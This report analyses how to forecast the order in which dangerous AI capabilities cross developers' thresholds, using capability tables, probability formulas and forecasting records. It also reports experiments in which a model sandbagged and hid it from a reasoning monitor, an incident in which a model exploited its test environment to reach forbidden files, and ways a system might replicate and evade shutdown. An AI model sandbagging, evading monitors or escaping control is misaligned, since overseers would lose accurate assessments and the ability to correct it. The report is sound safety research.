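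A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught the sandbagging on fewer than 11 per cent of the affected questions, compared with nearly 100 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they don't show that it hid abilities in its real assessments.

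The UK AI Security Institute's measurements suggest that this problem is growing. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra had a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes on mathematics problems, meaning that it could solve about half of the problems that would take a person that long. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about the content of its written reasoning 93 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems before, and it did not test whether the model would evade a monitor. But if future models conceal abilities, the recorded dates will be too late, and the order will also be wrong if models conceal some abilities more than others.

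### The order so far

The table below lists the main decisions that three developers have announced about dangerous capabilities. It includes negative and uncertain decisions, because a forecaster needs to know which capabilities have not yet arrived.

| Date | Developer | Capability and level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High | Treated as reached |
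| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Treated as reached |
| Early 2026 | Google DeepMind | Cybersecurity, critical level | Early-warning level reached, critical level not reached |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Could not rule out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Reached |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 | Treated as reached, as for earlier models |
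| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | New chemical and biological weapons, CB-2 | Not reached |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Automated AI research | Not reached |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Harmful manipulation, Tier 2 | Inconclusive |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | Biological and chemical, Critical | Not reached |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High | Not reached |

Of the three records, only OpenAI's gives a clear sequence. Its first High designation in biology came with ChatGPT agent, and its first in cybersecurity followed about seven months later. At the Critical level, cybersecurity came first and biology has not yet arrived. A forecaster who expected the order at High to repeat at Critical would have been wrong.

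One likely reason is that OpenAI's levels are not evenly spaced. The High level in biology covers helping novices with known threats, which mostly requires knowledge and troubleshooting. The Critical level requires creative design, and Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's tests for it. In one, the model had to predict which variants of a virus's outer shell would assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528, below the indicative threshold of 0.600 and almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. Progress in cybersecurity was much faster. In a test of 22 software targets similar to those OpenAI uses internally, Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

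However, the order changes between levels only if precautionary designations count. In September 2026, more than a year after its first High designation in biology, OpenAI still called that designation a precaution and said that laboratory studies might change its mind. By then, Astra had found and exploited unknown flaws in real software, which plainly meets the High level in cybersecurity. If a capability must be demonstrated to count, cyber came first at both levels. The invented table above shows the same problem, but with a delay of a few weeks instead of more than a year.

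Anthropic's record is less useful for determining the order because cybersecurity is not among the core dangers for which the company sets thresholds. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability and described Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released model at hacking, but did not announce that the model had crossed a threshold. Its decisions about CB-2 have also become harder. In June 2026, it called its decision for Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, though with some uncertainty. The main reason was that experts found the model weak at producing new ideas, overly optimistic about its plans and prone to mistakes that only specialists would notice.

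Anthropic released the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz agreed with the company that this model had not reached CB-2 either (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In one exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had not said what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. If the company cannot say this in advance, a forecaster is partly predicting how its staff will interpret the next results.

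Google DeepMind also uses a lower threshold as an early warning. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model reached this alert threshold in cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level, Google's term for the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An alert should not count as an arrival unless the forecast defines it as one. It is still useful for updating a forecast, since it shows that the model has come closer to the Critical Capability Level.

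The table is weak evidence about the order in which future capabilities will appear, because it has so few entries and most of them reflect one company's definitions. The dates also partly reflect release schedules, since developers tend to announce decisions when they publish a new model. Several capabilities could appear to arrive on the same day only because one system card covers them all.

### Automated AI research is close to a disputed line

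By November 2026, disagreement was sharpest over whether AI had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had found in September that Mythos 5.1 was well below the company's human researchers in ability. The model often stated guesses as facts, failed to check important claims and ignored instructions. The company had also seen no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI.

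Mowshowitz reports that shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the new model did not cross its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz disagreed. The estimate cannot settle the matter, because 1.9 is just below a doubling but the range extends well above it. The answer also depends on how long an acceleration must last to count as sustained.

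Outsiders can't easily check for acceleration because Anthropic keeps many of its internal measures of it secret. Anthropic also says that its indicators lag behind events, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent change. It could discover in the spring that a doubling had begun in the autumn. A forecast needs to specify whether arrival means the start of the acceleration or the date of the announcement, because another capability might arrive between the two.

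OpenAI's lower threshold may be easier to judge. The company tests its models on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 per cent, below the company's indicative threshold for High. But the test covers only debugging, and a model could excel at that without being able to choose which experiments to run.

### Replication in tests and in the world

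None of the decisions in the table is about autonomous replication, although developers have set thresholds for it in the past. In OpenAI's original framework of December 2023, the Critical level for model autonomy included the ability to survive and replicate in the wild, but the April 2025 version has no such threshold. In March 2024, Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 reported that the model was below the company's warning threshold for autonomous replication. Later that year, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* included an Autonomy domain, but the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) does not list it among the four main domains. For current models, a forecaster has to look mainly at evidence about the skills that replication would need.

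Some of that evidence comes from models that have got out of restricted environments, as in the Hugging Face incident. In another incident, during outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity. These incidents make it more plausible that a model could take an early step towards replication, but the developer did not report in either case that a model had made a working copy of itself.

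An AI system that passed a replication test would still be far from replicating outside one, because researchers can prepare the computers, provide the files and remove other obstacles. Outside a test, the system would first have to obtain its own weights, the numbers a developer produces by training a model. Companies guard these closely, and OpenAI has encrypted the saved versions of Astra and tightened access to them. The system would then need suitable hardware, a way to pay for it or otherwise keep it, and the ability to recover when people shut copies down. A small model with public weights might pass a replication test easily because it avoids the hardest part, obtaining the weights, while a more capable model with secret weights might never be able to copy itself.

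Forecasters should treat replication as two separate arrivals. The first would be when a system replicates in a specified test, starting from specified materials and without human help. The second would be when a system sustains replication in the world, for instance by keeping copies of itself running for 30 days without authorisation while people try to remove them. Success in the test will probably come first. The second arrival is harder to date because a system that replicates successfully may also avoid detection, so people might not discover it until months later.

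### Why persuasion is hardest to date

A cyberattack either works or fails, and testers can often tell which within hours. Persuasion is harder to test because it happens gradually in people's minds, and its effects mix with those of friends, news and ordinary advertising. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5.1 shows how difficult it is to set a threshold for persuasion.

The company sets two levels for harmful manipulation. At Tier 1, a model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several skilled groups or people. At Tier 2, it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight. A Tier 2 model must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

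To test for this, Anthropic gave a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training access to simulated social media platforms. The model had to run a several-week campaign while dealing with obstacles such as account bans. In one scenario the goal was to discourage people from voting, and in another it was to inflame social divisions. At the highest difficulty, the model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, which put it in the Tier 2 range.

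Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could not distinguish between levels of ability near the threshold. More importantly, another AI model simulated the targets, so the test could show that Mythos 5.1 was able to organise a campaign, but not that real people would trust it or change their minds.

The judgement had also changed quickly. In July, Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 5 "well below" the level needed for an autonomous operation. Opus 5 scored 23.5 and 26.0 on the same two scenarios, so on the second, only 2.5 points separated a model judged well below the threshold from one judged within its range. A small change in the test or its grading could move the capability's apparent arrival by several months.

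Experiments with real people would provide better evidence, but researchers cannot ethically run a deceptive campaign to stop people from voting. They can test milder forms of persuasion on volunteers, although people who know they are in an experiment may respond differently. Also, if the rule requires a changed belief to last six months, researchers must wait at least that long after the conversation to confirm an arrival.

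### When a framework changes during a forecast

Persuasion also illustrates a problem that better tests would not solve, which is that a developer can drop a capability from its framework before a forecast about it is settled. OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion as one of its main risk categories, but the company removed it in April 2025. A forecaster in 2024 might have predicted whether OpenAI's models would reach the High level first in persuasion or in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity reached High in February 2026, but that does not settle the forecast, because persuasion might have crossed the old threshold after its removal without any announcement.

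Google's framework changed in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation. The addition came in the third of four versions the company published between May 2024 and April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and the last version appeared without a press release. A forecaster who does not check the documents regularly could easily miss such a change.

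A company can also keep a category but change its definition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the new research threshold acceptable but argues that the weapons threshold is now narrower. It covers only models that can replace scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways AI might help someone create a new weapon. A model that would have crossed the old threshold might not cross the new one, which would make biological capabilities appear to arrive later.

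*Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier Anthropic system card, explains that the new version of the company's safety policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic also says that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of staff time, but a capability could then arrive without anyone announcing it.

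Forecasters can reduce these problems by writing the whole rule down at the start. For the Critical level in cybersecurity, a workable version would be:

- Arrival is the date on which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind first publishes a statement that one of its models meets the definition in OpenAI's framework of April 2025.
- Unreleased models count, but a statement that the company cannot rule out the level does not.
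- If OpenAI changes or withdraws the definition, three people named in advance apply the original wording to the published evidence.
- If they cannot reach a majority decision within 90 days, the forecaster leaves every pair involving this capability unscored.

Under this rule, Critical cyber capability arrived on 1 September 2026. The panel matters most for capabilities that have not arrived yet, because OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August. Forecasters should choose the panel before they know which answer would improve their scores.

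## How forecasts of dates become forecasts of order

Once forecasters have agreed on what counts as a capability's arrival, they can estimate when each capability will arrive. But separate forecasts of the dates do not determine the order, because they leave out how the dates depend on each other.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a cyber capability is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2031, and a biological one is equally likely to arrive in 2029 or 2032. The probability that the cyber capability arrives first depends on how the two arrival dates are correlated.

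| Link between the dates | Possible outcomes (cyber, biology) | Probability that cyber comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Both early or both late | 2028 and 2029, or 2031 and 2032 | 1.00 |
| No link | All four combinations, equally likely | 0.75 |
| One early, the other late | 2028 and 2032, or 2031 and 2029 | 0.50 |

The date forecasts are the same in every row. Averaging the dates of several experts would not supply the missing link either.

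### Distance, rate and shared pace

A simple model shows why the dates might move together. Each capability starts at some distance from its threshold, d, and closes that gap at its own rate, g. A shared pace of AI progress, s, multiplies every rate, and rises when developers get more computing power or find better ways of training models in general. The capability then arrives after

T = d / (s × g) years

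Capability A comes before capability B if d_A / (s × g_A) is smaller than d_B / (s × g_B). Since s appears on both sides, it cancels, and the condition becomes

d_A / g_A < d_B / g_B

In the invented example below, cyber has a gap of 2 and biology a gap of 3.

| | Cyber | Biology | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace, rates of 1 and 2 | 2 years | 1.5 years | Biology |
| Half the pace, same rates | 4 years | 3 years | Biology |
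| Normal pace, biology's rate cut to 1.4 | 2 years | 2.14 years | Cyber |

Halving the pace of all AI progress delays both capabilities by at least a year and a half but doesn't change their order. Slowing progress in biology alone by 30 per cent delays the biology capability by less than eight months but reverses the order.

The pace can also vary over time without changing the order. If all progress stopped for a year, every capability that had not yet arrived would come a year later. But the time between arrivals does depend on the pace. Biology leads by six months at the normal pace, a year at half that pace and three months at double. So planners who need to know whether they will have time to build a second defence must still forecast the pace.

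### Correlated arrival dates

In practice, forecasters are unsure about each capability's distance and rate as well as the shared pace. If they describe their uncertainty about the arrival dates with a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), the probability that A comes before B is

Φ( (μ_B − μ_A) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) )

μ_A and μ_B are the expected dates, and σ_A and σ_B are their standard deviations, which measure the uncertainty in each date. The correlation, ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and is high if a late arrival for one capability would make the forecaster expect a late arrival for the other. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula works because B's date minus A's date also follows a bell curve, with a mean of μ_B − μ_A and the standard deviation under the square root. A comes first when that difference is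 positive.

Suppose capability A is expected one year before capability B, and each date has a standard deviation of 3 years. If the dates are uncorrelated, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √18, or about 4.24 years, and A comes first with probability 0.59. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to √1.8, or about 1.34 years, and the probability rises to 0.77. The last column of the table adds a third capability, C, expected a year after B and equally uncertain.

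| Correlation between the dates | A before B | Full order A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A moderate correlation between the dates does little to help a forecaster predict their order. In this example, a correlation of 0.9 means that 90 per cent of the variance in each date comes from something the capabilities share, such as the pace of AI progress. Even at that level, a forecaster would get the full order of three capabilities wrong almost half the time.

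Order is easier to forecast than dates when most of the uncertainty is about the shared pace of progress and the expected gap between capabilities is large compared with the remaining uncertainty. If two capabilities are expected a year apart and their arrival dates have a correlation of 0.9, a forecaster has a 77 per cent chance of correctly naming which will arrive first, but only a 13 per cent chance of predicting a given date to within six months. A coin toss would name the first capability correctly half the time, so the comparison favours the order forecast. If the expected gap were one month, the chance of naming the first capability correctly would fall to 52 per cent.

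The normal distribution is a poor fit for capabilities that may arrive soon. A mean date two years away with a standard deviation of three years implies a 25 per cent chance that the capability has already arrived. Forecasters can avoid this by applying the formula to the logarithms of the waiting times. Logarithms also suit the simple model, where log T = log(d / g) − log s, because the shared pace s cancels when one capability's log waiting time is subtracted from another's.

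### How far AI abilities improve together

The correlation should be high if AI abilities mostly improve together, and benchmark results suggest they do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

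Other researchers have used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain many test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied a related method to 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, and found that one component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance. Both studies took their scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent.

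Part of this pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so two abilities can rise together without either causing the other. For forecasting an order, it is more useful to know whether a model that is unusually good at one ability for its release date is also unusually good at others. Zhu came close to testing this by adjusting every score for the model's release date. After the adjustment, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, so much of the common pattern seems to remain. The size of the fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall.

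The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the factor explained 92 per cent of the variance on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. The groups had eight and four models, so this is weak evidence. Zhu's larger sample, from July 2026, still had one dominant factor.

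None of these figures can serve directly as ρ in the formula, because they describe differences between models, while ρ describes a forecaster's uncertainty about two dates. Ordinary benchmarks are also weak evidence about persuasion, replication or laboratory work. The studies are a good reason to assume that ρ is well above zero, but not that it is as high as 0.9.

### Growth rates in different domains

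Researchers often measure AI progress by how long models' time horizons take to double. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares several types of task. For cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives estimates, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a separate study by Lyptus Research.

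| Domain | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, mathematics and science questions | 2 to 6 months | METR, July 2025 |
| Self-driving | About 20 months | METR, July 2025 |
| Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | AISI, from METR's data |
| Cyber, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | AISI |
| Cyber, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | AISI |
| Cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | Lyptus, in The Decoder |

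These figures fit the simple model if d is the number of doublings left before the threshold and g is the number of doublings per year. METR found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for coding and mathematics, but were growing at a similar rate. That is a difference in d of about five to seven doublings, or roughly two years at one doubling every four months. The time horizon for self-driving grows more slowly, so it would fall further behind every year.

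AISI's revision of its cyber estimate could change the forecast order if only cyber sped up, but not if other capabilities sped up by the same proportion. Suppose the cyber threshold is four doublings away and another capability is forecast to arrive in 24 months. At 8 months per doubling, cyber takes 32 months and comes second, while at 4.7 months it takes about 19 months and comes first. But if the other capability has sped up by the same proportion, that capability arrives in about 14 months and still comes first. At least some of the acceleration was probably shared, since METR's estimates for software also show faster growth from 2024.

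AISI reports that two 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since done substantially better in cyber than either of its trends predicted, although it could not tell whether they marked the start of a new trend.

Forecasters know how fast AI time horizons are growing better than they know how far those horizons are from a given threshold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human working time were systematically off. At 4.2 months per doubling, that would move an arrival date by about five months.

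A larger uncertainty is where the threshold lies on this scale. A forecaster may not know whether a threshold described in words corresponds to tasks that take a person 40 hours or 2,000. The difference is about 5.6 doublings, or two years at the same rate. This uncertainty is mostly separate for each capability, so it makes the order harder to predict even if all AI abilities advance together.

Biology has no comparable doubling time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead compares models with experts who have doctorates on open-ended biology questions. The best models scored about 40 per cent below the experts in 2022 and about 60 per cent above them in 2025. Success rates on self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Both results show rapid progress, but nobody can tell from them whether biology is advancing faster than cyber, because the scales differ.

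The measurements also become less reliable as models improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the longest task in AISI's cyber set takes an expert 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Forecasters may therefore have the least precise data when a capability is near its threshold.

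### When one capability is part of another

Some orders are impossible because one ability is a component of another. AISI tests models for "precursor" skills that a system would need before it could do something hazardous, and it treats self-replication as a prerequisite for evading human control. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a simulated attack on a company network that likewise requires models to chain different abilities together over 32 steps.

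A combined capability cannot arrive before the last of its essential parts. Suppose it needs three skills, each with an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If the three dates are independent, the probability that all three skills arrive by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. That probability rises to 0.5 if the skills always arrive together. The combined capability can also arrive later than the last of its parts. In AISI's tests of plasmid design (plasmids are rings of DNA used in genetic engineering), models could find the right sequences in databases but often failed to join them in the correct order.

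Prerequisites simplify an order forecast by ruling out some orders. With five capabilities, knowing that one must come before another cuts the number of possible orders from 120 to 60. If three must come in a fixed sequence, only 20 remain. The formula for normally distributed dates would give some probability to the impossible orders, so a forecaster should predict the date of the prerequisite and then the extra time until the capability that depends on it.

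However, a prerequisite capability has to be only as advanced as the later capability requires. An AI system might have to break into poorly protected computers to spread copies of itself, but it would not have to defeat the well-defended targets in OpenAI's Critical threshold. It could therefore replicate before reaching Critical in cybersecurity. It also might not need to hack at all if somebody gave it computers to run on.

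Automated AI research can affect when other capabilities arrive without being a component of them. If it sped them all up equally, they would arrive closer together but in the same order. If it mainly helped with abilities that developers can train and test on a computer, it could change the order. For instance, biology might be 12 months away and cyber 18 months away when automated research arrives. If automated research doubled the pace of progress in cyber but not in biology, cyber would arrive after 9 months, three months before biology.

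### Changes that affect only one capability

Developers can also change the order by training a model for a particular ability. How much they can change it depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so anything that improves a model in one area improves it everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once.

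The contingent world allows much larger changes in order, because a developer could stop investing in one ability while continuing to improve the rest. Epoch AI found some evidence for this world in a smaller pattern that remained after it removed the main one from the scores. In this pattern, Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not consider it strong evidence.

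Targeted training may be becoming more important. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including refinement for specific tasks. If these techniques mostly help with the tasks they target, abilities will be less correlated with one another than they were in the past. In the earlier example with dates a year apart, a fall in the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 would reduce the probability of the expected order from 0.77 to 0.63.

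A model's results can jump suddenly without a break in the underlying trend. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, had solved the institute's hardest simulated network attack in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Special training might explain the difference, but steady improvement can produce a similar jump in any task with many steps. If a model must complete 32 steps in a row, raising its success rate at each step from 90 to 99 per cent increases the share of attempts it finishes from about 3 per cent to 72 per cent.

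A developer could also slow one capability by removing hazardous material, such as papers on dangerous viruses, from a model's training data. In the simple model, this would lower biology's rate or increase its distance from the threshold and leave cyber unchanged, as in the example where cyber overtook biology. But one company's caution would not delay the capability's arrival if a rival was equally close to the threshold and kept the material in.

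Forecasters can allow for such a change by making a separate forecast for each scenario. Suppose cyber would come first with probability 0.30 if developers carried on as usual, and with probability 0.60 if all the leading developers removed the material. If the forecaster gives that removal a probability of 0.25, the overall probability that cyber comes first is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.60, or about 0.38.

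## What forecasters have predicted, and how it turned out

No published study appears to have asked forecasters to assign probabilities to the orders in which dangerous capabilities might arrive, or scored such a forecast. The closest equivalent is a small betting market on which of OpenAI's thresholds a model will cross first. Many forecasts give a date for a single capability, or the probability that it will arrive by a deadline, and comparing them suggests what order the forecasters expect.

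### Errors of pace and errors of order

A forecaster can misjudge how fast AI as a whole will progress, or which abilities will progress fastest. The table below shows invented waiting times, in months.

| | Biology | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| Everything comes sooner | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Biology and cyber swap places | 18 | 12 | 36 |

When everything comes sooner, each capability takes two thirds of the expected time. The order is still as forecast, so the only error is in pace. When biology and cyber swap places, the average waiting time is 22 months, as forecast, but the order is wrong.

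Most real forecasts contain both kinds of error, which can be separated by calculating the ratio of actual to forecast waiting time for each capability. If the ratios are similar, the forecaster mainly misjudged the pace. If they differ, the forecaster misjudged the capabilities relative to one another, but this changes the order only if the difference is large enough. In the example, the forecast wait for cyber is 1.5 times the wait for biology, so the order reverses only if biology's ratio is more than 1.5 times cyber's.

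Past forecasts contain large errors about how fast AI would progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, including experts in particular fields and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, but both did badly on mathematics. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. On three other AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. The mathematics result surprised the experts far more than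 the other three did, so they had misjudged more than AI's overall pace.

Forecasters still disagree about the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. These answers all concern one skill, so they don't show whether the same people disagree about the order in which capabilities will appear.

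### Forecasts of OpenAI's thresholds

The fairest comparison so far comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, which opened questions in July 2025 about when OpenAI would report reaching the High and Critical levels that the company had defined three months earlier. The question on AI self-improvement had 42 forecasters, but *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025) and the matching question on cybersecurity had only one each. The table lists the thresholds in order of their forecast dates.

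| Threshold | Forecast date | Outcome by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | 14 April 2026 | Treated as reached in July 2025, about nine months early |
| Cybersecurity, High | 20 April 2026 | Treated as reached in February 2026, about two months early |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | 23 April 2027 | Reached on 1 September 2026, almost eight months early |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | 16 August 2027 | Not reached |
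| AI self-improvement, High | 7 April 2029 | Not reached |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | October 2032 | Not reached |

All three arrivals came earlier than forecast, but in the predicted order. The forecast dates also implied that biology would be the first to reach High and cyber the first to reach Critical, which matches OpenAI's announcements.

Getting these three arrivals in the right order is less impressive than it looks. If each domain must reach High before Critical, there are 90 possible orders for the six thresholds, and three of them begin with the arrivals in the table, so a random guess would have one chance in 30 of doing as well. But most people would have put AI self-improvement last. Without that domain, there are only six possible orders, and a random guess would have one chance in six. The forecast also put biology only six days ahead of cyber at High, so it in effect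 predicted that the two would arrive together.

The waiting times suggest that forecasters misjudged the pace of progress in cybersecurity and made a separate mistake about biology. Counting from the day the questions opened, the two cyber levels arrived after roughly 75 and 65 per cent of the forecast time, while High in biology took about a tenth of the forecast time or less. The forecast order was still right because the biology mistake only lengthened biology's lead. If cyber, rather than biology, had arrived within a month, the order would have been wrong.

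The forecast order at High was also right only if OpenAI's precautionary decision about biology counts as an arrival.

Forecasters expected Anthropic to report reaching its AI research threshold two months before its biology threshold, the reverse of the order they expected at OpenAI. In Metaculus' *Dates that Anthropic reports an AI reached these AI R&D risk levels* (2025), the forecast from two people was August 2027 for Level 4, the lower of two thresholds for automated research. In Metaculus' *Date that Anthropic reports an AI reached CBRN level 4* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the forecast from three people was October 2027. At OpenAI, forecasters expected even the lower research threshold to come about 20 months after Critical in biology.

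These forecasts do not necessarily contradict each other, because the companies' thresholds differ and different people may have answered. The Anthropic questions may also be impossible to resolve as written, because the company has changed its thresholds in both areas.

### What an earlier survey implied

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) asked a larger group of 421 people to forecast whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels in four categories of its previous framework by the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The results below are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

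| Category | Rise in risk level | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Unsettled, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| CBRN | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |

Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a representative sample of experts.

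Their answers suggest an order, but a loose one. Suppose a forecaster gives autonomy a probability of 0.65 of arriving by the deadline and CBRN a probability of 0.30. Autonomy must then arrive in time without CBRN with a probability of at least

0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35

so the probability that autonomy comes first is at least 0.35. It could be as high as 1, if CBRN always arrives later whenever it arrives at all. The two probabilities are therefore compatible with anything from a modest belief that CBRN will come first to certainty that autonomy will.

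Autonomy and cyber reached Medium first, before April 2025, and OpenAI treated its models as High in biology that July. This order matches the ranking of the forecast probabilities, but it isn't a fair test of which domain was advancing faster, because autonomy and cyber only had to rise from Low to Medium, while CBRN had to reach High. OpenAI also changed its framework between the two events. For that reason, Binksmith and colleagues expected in May 2025 to leave the CBRN question unsettled, but the final grading counted it as a yes.

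Answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated, so people who expected fast progress on one measure tended to expect it on others. This suggests that respondents disagreed partly about the overall pace of progress. However, Epoch AI found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

The 2026 survey will be less useful for studying the order in which capabilities appear. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it covers benchmark scores, company revenues, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. The survey closed on 25 January, and its questions run to the end of the year.

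### A market on which threshold comes first

Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* asks directly about order, though only about first place. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet with play money, and the prices serve as probabilities. This market uses the definitions in OpenAI's framework of December 2023 and counts models from any developer, including unreleased ones. At one point, traders gave these probabilities:

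| Threshold | Probability of coming first |
|---|---|
| Carries out new machine-learning tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | 23% |
| Persuades as well as someone who can change opinion across a country | 19% |
| Helps someone with an introductory course create a known CBRN threat | 17% |
| Finds valuable attacks on well-defended targets and shows they work, without human help | 15% |
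| Enables a new kind of CBRN attack | 7% |
| Carries out an attack on a well-defended target, given a detailed strategy | 4% |
| None by 1 January 2030 | 15% |

The favourite depends on how a reader groups the options. AI research has the highest probability of any single option, but the two CBRN options add up to 24 per cent, which is slightly more. Combining the two cyber options raises cyber from 15 to 19 per cent, level with persuasion.

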